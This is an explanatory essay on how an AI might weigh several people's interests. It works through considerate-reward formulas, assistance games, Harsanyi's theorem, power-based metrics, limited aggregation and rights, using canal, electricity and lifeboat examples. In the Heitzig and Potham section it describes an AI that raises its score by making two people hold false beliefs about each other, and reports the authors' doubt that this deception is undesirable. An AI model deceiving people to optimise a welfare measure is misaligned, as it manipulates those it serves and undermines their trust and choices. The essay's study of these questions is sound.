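The loss-counting reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues is one of three formulas that the same researchers have proposed for making an AI considerate. They presented the approach at a conference in 2022. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, restated it as a way for an AI to take account of people with different values. While the AI is working, it receives only its own reward. When it finishes, it receives

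$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s'),$$

where r₁ is the reward for its own task, γ is a discount for delay, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and F measures how well others can do from that state. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. An AI with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else, and one with α₁ = 0 ignores its own task.

The three versions of F are the average of the other agents' prospects, the prospects of the agent who would do worst, and the loss-counting average. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compared them in a small grid. Six agents take turns to enter, each by its own entrance, and the AI goes first. Each agent wants to play with a doll, leave it somewhere and go out the way it came. Each loses a point for every step.

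An AI with no concern for the others takes the doll away. An AI that uses the average leaves the doll near most of the other entrances, while one that uses the worst case puts it where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. With the loss-counting version, the AI leaves the doll where it was found, because moving it would leave agent 6 worse off.

#### Alice's garden

The researchers can also give each person a separate coefficient. In their example, the AI, Alice and Bob each try to reach an exit and lose one point for every step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if somebody walks on her flowers. The AI gives itself and Bob a coefficient of 1.

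If the AI ignores Alice, it walks through the garden. If her coefficient is 1, it walks around it. If her coefficient is 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path.

We assume that Bob's walk would make Alice lose 20 points. If her coefficient is 10, keeping him out is worth 200 to the AI, which is enough to justify the fence and a few extra steps for Bob. If her coefficient is 1, keeping him out is worth only 20. The fence is worthwhile only if her coefficient is somewhat above 2.5.

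Bob is therefore worse off than if the AI had stayed away, and the three of them together lose more than 50 points to save Alice 20. Many people would still side with Alice because it is her garden. But the formula doesn't include who owns the garden, so it would give the same result, a fence, if the flowers grew on a public path and Alice merely disliked seeing people walk there.

#### How much caring is too much?

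*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* includes an experiment on the size of the coefficient. Two agents use a workshop one after the other to make a box, and both need the same key. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second cannot make anything. With a small positive coefficient, the first agent returns the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. With a much larger one, it also carries materials to the workshop for the second agent. It loses more reward by doing this than the second agent gains, so their average reward falls.

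Ignoring the discount, an AI that gives itself and one other agent equal coefficients maximises their total. Unequal coefficients cannot improve that total and may reduce it, so a designer who gives someone extra weight needs a reason other than the total, such as that person's poverty or a promise.

One such reason is that a person has less than others. The 2024 paper suggests larger coefficients for those with lower expected returns. If the poorer farmer under each option gets a weight above 1.5 and the richer farmer gets a weight of 1, the AI opens the gate halfway. Even a weight of 1,000 would not make it mend the leak instead, because the extra weight goes to whichever farmer is poorer, and with the gate shut that is B, not A.

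Combining coefficients with the worst-off rule can produce the opposite of what the designer wants. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues multiply each agent's expected return by its coefficient and then take the lowest result. When agents lose a point for every step, returns are negative, so a larger coefficient makes an agent look worse off and the AI does more to help it. At the canal, the payoffs are positive, so the effect is reversed. If A's coefficient is 3 and B's is 1, A's payoffs count as 18, 9, 15 and 18. The AI then gets the highest minimum by opening the gate fully, which halves A's harvest, even though the designer gave A the larger coefficient to make the AI care more about him.

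### People who exaggerate what they stand to lose

The considerate AI starts with a list of how good each state is for each person. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed how to get a realistic list. If the AI asks the farmers how good each state is for them, they have a reason to lie.

Suppose the AI uses the plain sum and A claims that opening the gate fully would leave him with 1 point instead of 3. The total for that option falls from 12 to 10, so the AI opens the gate halfway. If A also claims that a shut gate gives him 9 points instead of 6, mending the leak has the highest total, 12, and he keeps his whole harvest. B can respond by exaggerating the value of the water. A can also gain under the worst-off rule by pretending to be poor.

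Watching what people do may be more reliable than asking them. In an assistance game, an AI helps a person whose goal it doesn't know and learns about the goal from the person's behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends this to several people. Each first demonstrates what they want by working at it themselves, and then the AI acts for all of them. In simplified notation, one person's total utility is

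$$U = p\,V(\text{own work}) + V(\text{AI's work}),$$

where V is the value to that person of what the work produces and p is how much their own work matters relative to the AI's.

If p is very small, people care only about how their demonstration influences the AI. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard then applies. It concerns straightforward procedures, in which everyone has a best way to act whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that every such procedure lets one person choose from a fixed set, allows only two possible outcomes, or picks at random among procedures of these kinds. None of them weighs everyone's stakes across a full range of options.

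In a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a way round the theorem. In games they call collegial, people earn enough of their reward through their own work that their best plan is to work honestly, which reveals their preferences.

The formula shows why. Suppose a misleading demonstration costs someone at least d in the value of their own work, and the most they could gain by misleading the AI is g. They have no reason to mislead it if

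$$p\,d > g.$$

If A has to plant a crop he dislikes in order to look desperate for water, he may lose more from the wasted season than he gains from the water. But the condition becomes harder to meet as the AI does more of the work, and it helps little with people who cannot work at all. Even if A works honestly, his work can show how much wheat he would give up for a day's rest, but not whether a day's rest matters more to him than to B.

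### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Applied to an AI, it has three conditions:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The AI also ranks gambles by expected utility, and everyone agrees on the probabilities.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI, and if everybody prefers one of them, the AI prefers it too.

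Harsanyi proved that the AI must then rank options by a weighted sum,

$$W(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o).$$

The proof uses the fact that the expected utility of a coin toss is halfway between the utilities of its two results. By the third condition, the AI's utility depends only on people's utilities. So whenever each person's utility is halfway between its values for two results, the AI's utility must be too. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, possibly plus a constant, has this property.

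Other rules, such as the worst-off rule, can make an AI refuse a coin toss that everyone prefers, or override its result. Suppose a pump can give A's field 10 points and B's none, or the reverse, or give each field 4 because switching between them wastes water. Both farmers would rather toss a coin for the pump, which gives each an expected 5 points, than divide it. If the AI applies the worst-off rule to the final harvests, it refuses the toss because the loser would get nothing. If it applies the rule to expected harvests, it allows the toss, but once the coin lands in A's favour, the rule requires it to divide the pump after all.

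An AI that maximises the sum has neither problem, but it has no reason to toss the coin, since giving the pump to A outright also produces 10 points. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, because it gives B a chance. If he is right, the AI's ranking of gambles should depend on something besides their results, and the second condition is too strong.

Without the requirement that everyone agree on the probabilities, an AI would break the third condition if it refused Ana and Ben their vote, which each of them expects to win.

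The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Setting w at 1 or at 100 satisfies all three conditions, although the AI opens the gate fully in one case and mends the leak in the other. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by considering what somebody would choose if they had an equal chance of being each person affected. The two farmers are in a similar position when they draw lots for their fields and agree to open the gate fully. But anyone who imagines being either farmer must compare how good it would be to live as A, with A's tastes, and as B, with B's, which Robbins thought nobody could do.

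### When unequal weights destroy an option

Weights can also come from bargaining, and then they partly reflect who could most easily do without the AI. Turner pointed out a risk in following such a bargain too literally. Suppose an AI serves two people, one who likes only tea and one who likes only coffee. At first it makes one cup of each per turn. It can switch to making two cups of tea or two cups of coffee, but it can never switch back.

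Let θ be the weight on the coffee drinker's utility and 1 − θ the weight on the tea drinker's. Making both drinks scores θ + (1 − θ) = 1 per turn, coffee alone scores 2θ, and tea alone scores 2(1 − θ). If θ is 0.51, coffee alone scores 1.02, so the AI gives up tea forever. Any unequal weights lead it to permanently destroy what one person wants. If the weights are equal, all three options score 1, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them.

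This extreme result depends on the second cup being worth as much as the first. If it were worth half as much, the AI would keep making both drinks for any θ between one third and two thirds. But a slight advantage in the weights can still lead to an irreversible loss.

Turner thought the loss might be acceptable if the two people never dealt with each other again, but usually they will. Suppose the tea drinker may later find a diamond, which has no value to her but is worth 1,000 cups to the coffee drinker. If the AI can still make tea, she can trade the diamond for the right to reprogram the AI. If the AI has already switched to coffee, she has nothing to gain from the trade, and the coffee drinker never gets the diamond.

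It would be very hard for the AI to predict every such deal. Turner proposed that it act as though people will renegotiate, and value states from which it could still serve each of them well. Its reward in state s would be

$$\theta u_c(s) + (1-\theta)u_t(s) + \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[\theta V_c(s) + (1-\theta)V_t(s)\Big].$$

Here u is what each person gets now, V is the most the AI could achieve for that person from now on if it served nobody else, and p is the chance of a new agreement each turn. The reward comes from assistance games. If an AI believed with probability θ that coffee was its true goal, and expected to find out at some point, it would maximise this reward. It would discount later turns more steeply because the wait might end before then.

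Suppose people value each turn 10 percent less than the one before, and the chance of a new agreement is 10 percent per turn. We can calculate from Turner's formula that the AI keeps both drinks available for any θ between about 0.26 and 0.74. If the coffee drinker's weight is 0.9, the AI still gives up tea. The tea drinker also gains little from the delay if she never finds anything to trade, because the coffee drinker can then have the AI switch to coffee.

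Turner listed other limits. The proposal doesn't include a way to specify what each person wants, or to ensure that people can still correct the AI when they reach a new agreement. If there are several AIs, one that can make tea might still stop another from making it. The comparison with assistance games is imperfect, since being unsure which of two goals is right differs from serving two people at once. He had spent less than 20 hours on the idea and had hardly considered cases with more than two people.

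### Combining people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take a different approach to comparing people. Their AI adds up each person's squared chances of reaching her possible goals. The total, X, is roughly the number of goals she can reliably achieve. Someone who can choose freely between two outcomes has an X of 2, and someone with no choice has an X of 1. At any given moment, the AI ranks situations by

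$$-\sum_h X_h^{-\xi},$$

where h runs over the people affected and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. If ξ is 1, the AI tries to make the sum of 1/X as small as possible. If we treat the harvests at the canal as values of X, that sum is 0.67 for the shut gate, 0.44 for the fully open gate, 0.37 for the half-open gate and 0.5 for mending the leak, so the AI opens the gate halfway.

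The formula works against inequality because 1/X falls quickly at first and then levels off. Raising X from 1 option to 2 lowers 1/X by 0.5, but raising it from 2 to a billion lowers 1/X by less than another 0.5. Losses are easier to offset among people with many options. If one person loses one of 100 options, the AI can make up for it by giving two more to someone else who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

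Heitzig and Potham also worked out how the AI would divide resources between two people. It divides them equally if each extra unit adds no more doublings of X than the last. If each extra unit adds more than the last, the AI may give everything to one person. The formula therefore favours equal power only up to a point and can favour very unequal wealth.

The chance of reaching a goal always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can claim a huge score for a single goal. This prevents one kind of exaggeration, but only because the designer has decided that every goal counts equally. Ana may want the footbridge more than everything else together, yet losing it counts as losing one goal among thousands. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the world into goals. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the AI learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly,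 but it would then have to find out what people want.

#### What the tests cover

In the 2025 paper's one experiment with a learning agent, a robot shares a small grid with a simulated person who is stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging evidence that the measure of one person's power can produce helpful behaviour. But because there was only one person in the grid, the experiment didn't test the part of the formula that combines the power of different people.

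Heitzig and Potham have studied conflicts between people only in theory. In one worrying example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person therefore does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

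If both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. The AI can get a better result by making each believe that the other will refuse, so that both cooperate. With ξ at 1, this lowers the sum of 1/X from 10 to about 3.6. It also raises the plain sum of their chances from 1.33 to 1.5, so an AI that added up utilities would have the same reason to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for creating false beliefs, but they are not sure that the deception is undesirable, because it increases people's combined power.

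#### Protecting someone's last choice

In their 2026 paper, which has no experiments, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. One requires the AI to treat people alike whoever they are, so nobody has to set a separate weight for each person. Under another, some losses of power are so great that no gain to one equally powerful person can make up for them.

The designer still has to choose ξ, which determines how far that protection goes. Suppose everyone has two options and the AI considers leaving one person with none to choose between. No gain to k other people can make up for this if

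$$k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

With ξ at 1, the value in the 2025 experiment, the protection holds against only one other person's gain. If two others each went from two options to five, the sum of 1/X would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, and the AI would take away the first person's last choice. To protect that choice against gains to a million others, the designer would have to set ξ at about 20. The AI would then act almost as if it followed the worst-off rule, and would do very little for anyone except the person with the least power.

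## Can many small setbacks outweigh one large one?

Heitzig and Potham's formula protects a person's last choice only until enough other people stand to gain. The same problem arises when other people stand to lose. Suppose an AI that runs a city's electricity supply has to reduce demand, either by cutting off one house or by slightly lowering the voltage for the million other residents. The resident of the house would lose 100 points of attainable utility, while each of the others would lose 0.001 points. We again assume that points are comparable between people.

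Lowering the voltage causes a total loss of 1,000 points, ten times as much as cutting off the house, so an AI that uses the plain sum cuts off the house. Its choice depends on the loss per person, which nobody could measure. If that loss were 0.00009 instead of 0.001, the total would be 90 and the AI would lower the voltage.

If everyone starts at the same level, an AI that uses the worst-off rule lowers the voltage, however many people that affects. But it would also let a million people lose 99 points each to save one person from losing 100. Many people think the plain sum gives the wrong answer in the first case and the worst-off rule gives the wrong answer in the second. Philosophers have been trying since the 1970s to find a view that avoids both results.

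### Does anyone suffer the total?

The philosopher John Taurek argued in *Should the numbers count?* (1977) that suffering doesn't add up across people. If many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Likewise, nobody in the city loses 1,000 points, so on his view the total gives the AI no reason to cut off the house.

Taurek applied the same reasoning to lives. In his best-known example, six people need a drug to survive. One needs your whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that you should save the five just because there are more of them, and said he would toss a coin, which gives all six an equal chance.

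Most philosophers reject Taurek's view. Derek Parfit replied that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person. Taurek is right that no one experiences the sum of everyone's losses, but it doesn't follow that the fifth death in a group matters less than the first. His argument also makes it hard to explain why an AI should prefer a fire that kills one person to a fire that kills five.

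### Comparing claims one person at a time

T. M. Scanlon offered a less extreme way to avoid adding up small losses in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, contractualism, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle because of how it affects any one person, but they may not add their objections together.

In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. Jones's objection to the pain is stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing part of the match, so the station should help him however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, the AI in the city should lower the voltage, because the resident of the house can object to losing 100 points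 and each other person can object only to losing 0.001.

Numbers still matter in some cases. Scanlon allows them to break ties between equal burdens, so you should give the drug to the five.

If we always sided with the person who has the most to lose, we would have to give up almost anything to protect them. Munoz-Darde, in *The distribution of numbers*, imagines a disease that kills one in a hundred million people in their mid-teens. Researchers could find a cure if society gave them everything it now spends on education, the arts and the humanities. No pupil would lose as much as the teenager who would die, yet many people would hesitate to close every school and university.

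Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, objects with a case in which Jack and many others are equally badly off and will all die at 30 without treatment. Doctors can either enable Jack alone to live to 70 or give everyone, including Jack, five more years. Jack could gain 40 years and nobody else could gain more than five, so a strict one-by-one comparison favours treating him alone, even if a million others would die at 30 as a result. Parfit thinks this conclusion is clearly false.

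Parfit would give everyone the five years even if there were only six other people. Together with Jack, they would then gain 35 years, fewer than Jack would gain alone, so Parfit is not simply adding up years. He thinks utilitarians are right to count numbers but wrong to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed. On this view, an AI could count everyone's losses but give more weight to people who are worse off, as some of the rules for the canal do. That would help the resident of the house only if the extra weight were large enough, and however large it was, the losses of enough people on the other side would outweigh it.

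### An argument for full aggregation

Those who would add up every loss have to accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most of us are already committed to this, because we accept two other judgements:

- It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.

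The first is plausible because we would expect five deaths among the five million. The second fits ordinary behaviour, since people with headaches accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive to a chemist's. Together they imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

The argument has two weak points. Someone who compares claims one at a time can reject the first judgement, because a person certain to die has a much stronger complaint than anyone facing a tiny risk. Michael Otsuka has defended a position of this kind, though it is uncomfortable when we expect the tiny risks to kill five people. The argument also assumes that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. The philosopher Larry Temkin is willing to consider giving up that assumption, though doing so would be a major concession.

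### Counting only claims that are close enough

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep the most plausible part of each view. Many people would save a large number from paralysis rather than save one person from death, but would not let anyone die to prevent headaches. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgements with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Each person who stands to lose something has a claim to help, which is stronger the more help would benefit her and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under the principle, one should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims.

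Scanlon had suggested something similar in 1998, as a qualification to his view. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) tries to justify it without directly counting numbers.

For example, suppose a claim's strength is the number of points at stake, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. One person stands to lose 100 points.

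| Loss to each of the others | How many others | Their total | Do their claims count? | Whom the AI spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | No | The one |
| 9 | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | No | The one |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | Yes | Either (tie) |
| 10 | 11 | 110 | Yes | The eleven |

The AI lowers the voltage, as most people would want. But the second and fourth rows are hard to accept together. Eleven people who each lose 10 points outweigh the one person, while a million who each lose 9 do not, and any exact threshold leads to this kind of result.

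The threshold also needs a justification. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) proposes that a claim should count if we could sympathise with the person's desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would rather keep her legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache. This test offers a reason for the threshold but doesn't give designers a number they could program.

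### A third option can change the ranking

The next cases use the same threshold of a tenth and assign 100 points to death, 26 to severe impairment and 5 to mild impairment. So severe impairment counts against death, and mild impairment counts against severe impairment but not against death.

Suppose an AI can save either ten people from severe impairment, for a total of 260, or a hundred people from mild impairment, for a total of 500. It saves the hundred. Now it learns that it could instead save one dying person, who scores 100. With that option available, mild impairment no longer counts, and 260 is more than 100, so the AI saves the ten. The option of saving the dying person has changed the AI's choice between the other two, even though the AI doesn't take it. The option of poisoning the canal had the same effect when we put both farmers on a common scale.

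Defenders of limited aggregation reply that the dying person's presence is morally important even if nobody saves him. Voorhoeve and Frances Kamm argue that it would be disrespectful to leave him to die in order to prevent mild impairments, but not to prevent severe ones. In *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Tomlin, a critic of the view, finds this reply convincing. But the reply implies that a designer cannot test such an AI on pairs of options and assume that its preferences will stay the same when it has more options.

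### Which claim sets the standard?

Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. If a claim must be strong enough compared with the strongest one to count, "the strongest one" could mean the strongest claim overall or the strongest in the opposing group. He argues that both readings lead to absurd results.

Suppose we compare every claim with the strongest claim in any group and ignore those that are much weaker. A lifeboat crew can save a hundred people from mild impairment (500 points in total) or ten from severe impairment (260), and sets off towards the hundred. It then learns that it could also save a dying person who is with them. Mild impairment no longer counts, so the claims in that group now add up to only 100. Under this rule, the crew should now turn around and help the ten instead, because it learned that going to the hundred would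 also save a life.

Suppose instead that we compare each claim only with those in the opposing group. Four people face severe impairment (26 points each, 104 in total) and one person faces death (100), so the AI saves the four. Now one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the four. The mild impairment in the dying person's group counts, because the strongest opposing claim is 26 points. The billion mild impairments in the other group don't count, because the opposing group includes a death. The dying person's group now has 105 points against 104, so the AI helps those two people instead of the other billion and four.

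Tomlin feared that no rule could avoid both kinds of result. The appeal to respect doesn't help, because in the second case the AI was already willing to let the dying person die for the sake of the four, and it is hard to see how saving a billion more people along with them would disrespect him.

One answer is to match claims against each other in stages, as in sequential claims-matching, which Van Gils developed in a thesis written partly with Tomlin. Roughly, the AI takes the strongest claim, sets it against enough relevant claims on the other side to balance it, and then repeats this with the claims that are left. In the second case, the four severe impairments balance the death. That leaves one mild impairment against a billion, so the AI saves the larger group. In the lifeboat case, four of the ten severe impairments balance the death, and the hundred mild impairments easily outweigh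 the remaining six, so the boat stays on course.

This removes the worst results, but a designer would still have to decide how to match the claims and what to do with any parts left over. Mann (2026) also defends limited aggregation against its critics and extends it.

#### Two decisions or one

Matching creates a different problem, which Joe Horton raised in 2018. Suppose an AI makes two decisions:

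- It can save one person from death or a million from mild impairment. The million don't count, so it saves the one.
- It can save 21 people from mild impairment (105 points) or four from severe impairment (104). All the claims count, so it saves the 21.

Now suppose the AI has to choose between the two groups it saved and the two it didn't. The four severe impairments balance the death, which leaves 21 mild impairments against a million, so the AI saves the groups it didn't save before. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* replies that limited aggregation can't avoid reversals like this, but that they are not devastating. That may be enough for a philosopher, but the designer of an AI also has to specify when two decisions count as one, because that affects who loses.

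#### Dividing a budget

Tomlin also points out that many real decisions are not contests between groups. Suppose a hospital can save a dying person cheaply and spend the rest of its money preventing either a few severe impairments or many mild ones, which cost much less to prevent. If mild impairments don't count because somebody is dying, the hospital must spend the rest on the severe ones. But it is saving the dying person anyway, so it seems odd to ignore the people with mild impairments out of respect for him.

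The hospital could instead decide on the dying person's claim first and then compare the remaining patients. This works here, but when the life-saving treatment is expensive and the hospital decides against it, Tomlin thinks it is unclear whether the hospital may spend the money saved on patients whose claims were too weak to compete with the dying person's.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will lose

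Sometimes the AI knows that one person will suffer a large loss but not who. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues that cases involving risk show that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate.

Kowalczyk's *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (2024) gives an example of the structure these arguments share. A cruise ship has sunk. One passenger is on a desert island and will die of thirst, and all the others are on a second island, where they will get migraines. You can take water to only one of the islands. If you go to the desert island, the passenger there will survive with a migraine. It is foggy, and each passenger is equally likely to be the one in danger.

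Under limited aggregation, you should go to the desert island, whoever is on it. But then every passenger is certain to have a migraine. If there are a million passengers and you go to the other island, each has a one in a million chance of dying and is otherwise fine. Most people would accept that risk to avoid a migraine, so limited aggregation requires you to do what every passenger would ask you not to do.

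The electricity case works the same way if the AI picks the house at random from the million and one. Each resident loses an expected 0.0001 points if the AI cuts off one house and about 0.001 if it lowers the voltage, so everybody has better prospects if it cuts off a house.

A person who would accept no risk of death, however small, could resist this argument, so Kowalczyk constructed a puzzle that doesn't involve risk-taking. One person on island A will die, a thousand on island B will each lose an arm, and a million on island C will each lose a finger. Losing an arm is close enough to dying to count against it, and losing a finger is close enough to losing an arm, but not to dying. When the islands are compared in pairs, limited aggregation therefore favours B over A, C over B, and A over C.

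Your ship is in fog, equally likely to be in one of three positions: near island A with B farther off, near B with C farther off, or near C with A farther off. The remaining island is always out of reach. Limited aggregation requires you to go to the farther island in each position. But always going to the nearer island gives every islander the same one in three chance of rescue and spares those you save a stressful delay, so everyone would prefer you to do that.

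Defenders can apply their view to people's expected losses instead of their final ones. In the fog, nobody has a strong claim, so you sail to the island where you can prevent the migraines. But if the fog lifts and you can see who is on the desert island, you have to turn round, although you knew all along that somebody was there. If defenders apply the view to final losses, they avoid the turn but must accept that everyone would have preferred a different policy. Walen (2020) argues in *Risks and weak aggregation* that neither method suits every case, because people's claims conflict at the time of the decision in some cases but not in others.

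### The same choice many times over

Suppose the AI has to choose between a house and the voltage many times, with a different house at risk each time. The small losses add up for each resident.

| Number of decisions | If the AI always lowers the voltage | If the AI always cuts off a house |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A million residents lose 0.001 each | One resident loses 100 |
| 10,000 | Everyone loses about 10 | 10,000 residents lose 100 each |
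| 100,000 | Everyone loses about 100 | 100,000 residents lose 100 each |
| 1,000,001 | Everyone loses 1,000 | Everyone loses 100 |

If the AI always protects the one person facing a large setback, then after slightly more than 100,000 decisions it has left every resident worse off, including those whose houses it would otherwise have cut off. At one decision a minute, this takes about ten weeks.

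Parfit made the argument in 2003, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012). In a community of just over a million people, each act can give one person an extra year of life or give a million others an extra minute each. If everyone gets one turn as the person who could get the year, always choosing the year gives each person one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives each person a million minutes, or about 1.9 years.

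Gustafsson (2015), in *Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle*, shows that the conflict is general. An agent that always prevents much more serious harms to a few people, rather than minor harms to many, will in some possible cases knowingly carry out a sequence of acts that leaves everyone worse off. Raising the threshold for "much more serious" doesn't remove the conflict.

#### Does a bad series make each choice wrong?

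The blog post concludes that protecting the one is wrong even if the choice comes up only once. In the comments, a reader objected that fifty doses of a painkiller in fifty minutes would be harmful, though one dose would not. The post's author answered that the doses interact, whereas sparing Bob a year of pain is worth the same whether or not we also spare Jim. The reader agreed about the consequences but suggested that the number of repetitions might still affect which principles people could reasonably reject.

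Scanlon's more recent work, *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), supports the reader's suggestion. He explains that contractualism judges principles rather than single acts, partly because small effects can build up within one person's life. If the AI will make a million and one decisions, each resident can compare losing 1,000 points under one principle with losing 100 under the other. Everyone has reason to prefer that the AI cut off houses, and we can conclude this without adding one person's loss to another's.

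Tomlin suggests something similar about limited aggregation. He thinks it is better to apply the view to the whole policy, because healthcare systems make the same kinds of decision repeatedly and a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be serious enough to count against a death. In the city, the small losses begin to count after 10,000 decisions, when each resident has lost about 10 points. The AI would then compare a million people losing 10 points each with 10,000 people losing 100 each, and choose to cut off houses.

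*Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu, 2021) defends limited aggregation differently. Wu argues that Horton's challenge doesn't depend on risk, because the same problem arises when a person makes several decisions with certain results. On Wu's view, limited aggregation conflicts with principles about how choices made at different times must fit together. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also clash with our intuitions about when people may favour their own interests.

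#### When repetition matters

The sources are about doctors, rescuers and health systems, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that makes enough decisions. It holds only if the same people bear the small losses each time, those losses add up, and the large losses fall on different people. If the AI would otherwise cut off the same house every time, each decision to lower the voltage saves that resident 100 points and takes 0.001 from everyone else, so the policy never becomes worse for her. If people forget a slight drop in voltage by the evening, 100,000 such drops may not add up to a loss of 100 points.

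To judge the policy as a whole, the AI must also know roughly how many decisions it will make. Under limited aggregation, it should lower the voltage every time if it will make 5,000 decisions, but cut off houses from the start if it will make 20,000. The designer must decide whether to count one day's decisions, all the decisions the AI will ever make, or the decisions of every AI that affects the same residents.

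Even with a reliable count, cutting off houses isn't always better for everyone than lowering the voltage. After 20,000 decisions to lower the voltage, each resident would have lost about 20 points. Cutting off houses instead spares most residents that loss, but 20,000 residents lose 100 points each. The AI can justify this to them only by adding up what everyone else has gained or by pointing out that, beforehand, they had the same good prospects as their neighbours.

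## Should rights decide which setbacks are allowed?

The rules for weighing losses depend on the size of each loss and who bears it, but not on how it comes about. Suppose A loses two points because C opens a better fruit stall, and two more because D steals from his till. The plain sum counts these losses equally. Most people would say that A has a complaint against D but not against C, because D violated A's right to his money, while C did nothing that A had a right to prevent. A designer could build this distinction into an AI by forbidding it to violate anyone's rights but allowing it to cause other setbacks.

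### Losing and being wronged

John Stuart Mill discussed losses like A's in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, but he denied that it should prevent every such harm. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss and disappointment. Yet he wrote that society "admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to protection from this kind of suffering. He thought it should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

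Mill thought the losers' disappointment counted for something, but he accepted it because he believed people in general do better if everyone can pursue their aims without being deterred by such losses. In trade, for example, he thought free competition was the most effective way to get cheap and good products. This reason depends on the effects of competition, so it could fail if those effects changed.

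The philosopher Joel Feinberg made the distinction more exact in *Harm to Others* (1984). He distinguished setting back someone's interests from wronging them, which means violating their rights. In his view, a law against harming others should apply only to conduct that does both. Feinberg wrote about interests rather than goals, but we can draw the same distinction for setbacks to A's harvest or business.

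| | The AI violates A's rights | The AI violates no rights |
|---|---|---|
| A suffers a setback | It takes water that A owns, and his wheat fails | It helps C run a better stall, and A loses customers |
| A suffers no setback | It takes water that A owns in a wet year, when he would not have missed it | It mends a leak |

An AI that avoids setbacks takes no action in the top row, while one that respects rights takes no action in the left column. The second AI is freer to help C but less free to take water that nobody will miss.

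### Rights as side constraints

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints. They limit what each agent may do, and nobody may trade them against benefits. Pomona College's lecture notes *Nozick on Rights* explain the idea with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten others. If his goal were to minimise rights violations, whoever committed them, he would carry out the execution, because one violation is fewer than ten. Under a side constraint, he may not kill the innocent person, even though the rioters will then kill ten.

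To write the difference in symbols, let v_j be the number of violations agent j commits if the AI takes option o, and let W be whatever rule the AI uses to rank options.

$$\text{Minimising violations: } \min_o \sum_j v_j(o) \qquad\qquad \text{Side constraint: } \max_o W(o) \ \text{ subject to } \ v_{AI}(o) = 0$$

An AI at the canal could be in the sheriff's position. Suppose three farmers will each steal a neighbour's water tonight unless the AI drains the canal, which would also deprive A of water he owns. An AI that minimises rights violations would drain it, because that commits one violation to prevent three, while an AI that treats rights as a side constraint would leave A's water alone.

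Nozick based these constraints on the fact that people lead separate lives. He wrote that using someone for another person's ends fails to respect the fact that "his is the only life he has" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022). According to Essential Scholars, Nozick thought anyone who rejects this view of rights must either reject morality altogether or deny that each person is unique.

That seems too strong. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A has only one life, which is a good reason not to treat him as a mere resource for B. But it doesn't follow that nobody may ever take a litre of A's water, whatever is at stake.

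#### The canal with rights

Suppose A has a right that the AI not use the gate to reduce his expected harvest below 5 points. The AI then can't open the gate fully, because that would leave him with 3. Of the other options, opening it halfway has the highest total, so an AI that uses the plain sum opens it halfway. A gets one point less than he would with the gate shut, but he has no complaint because he has no right to that point.

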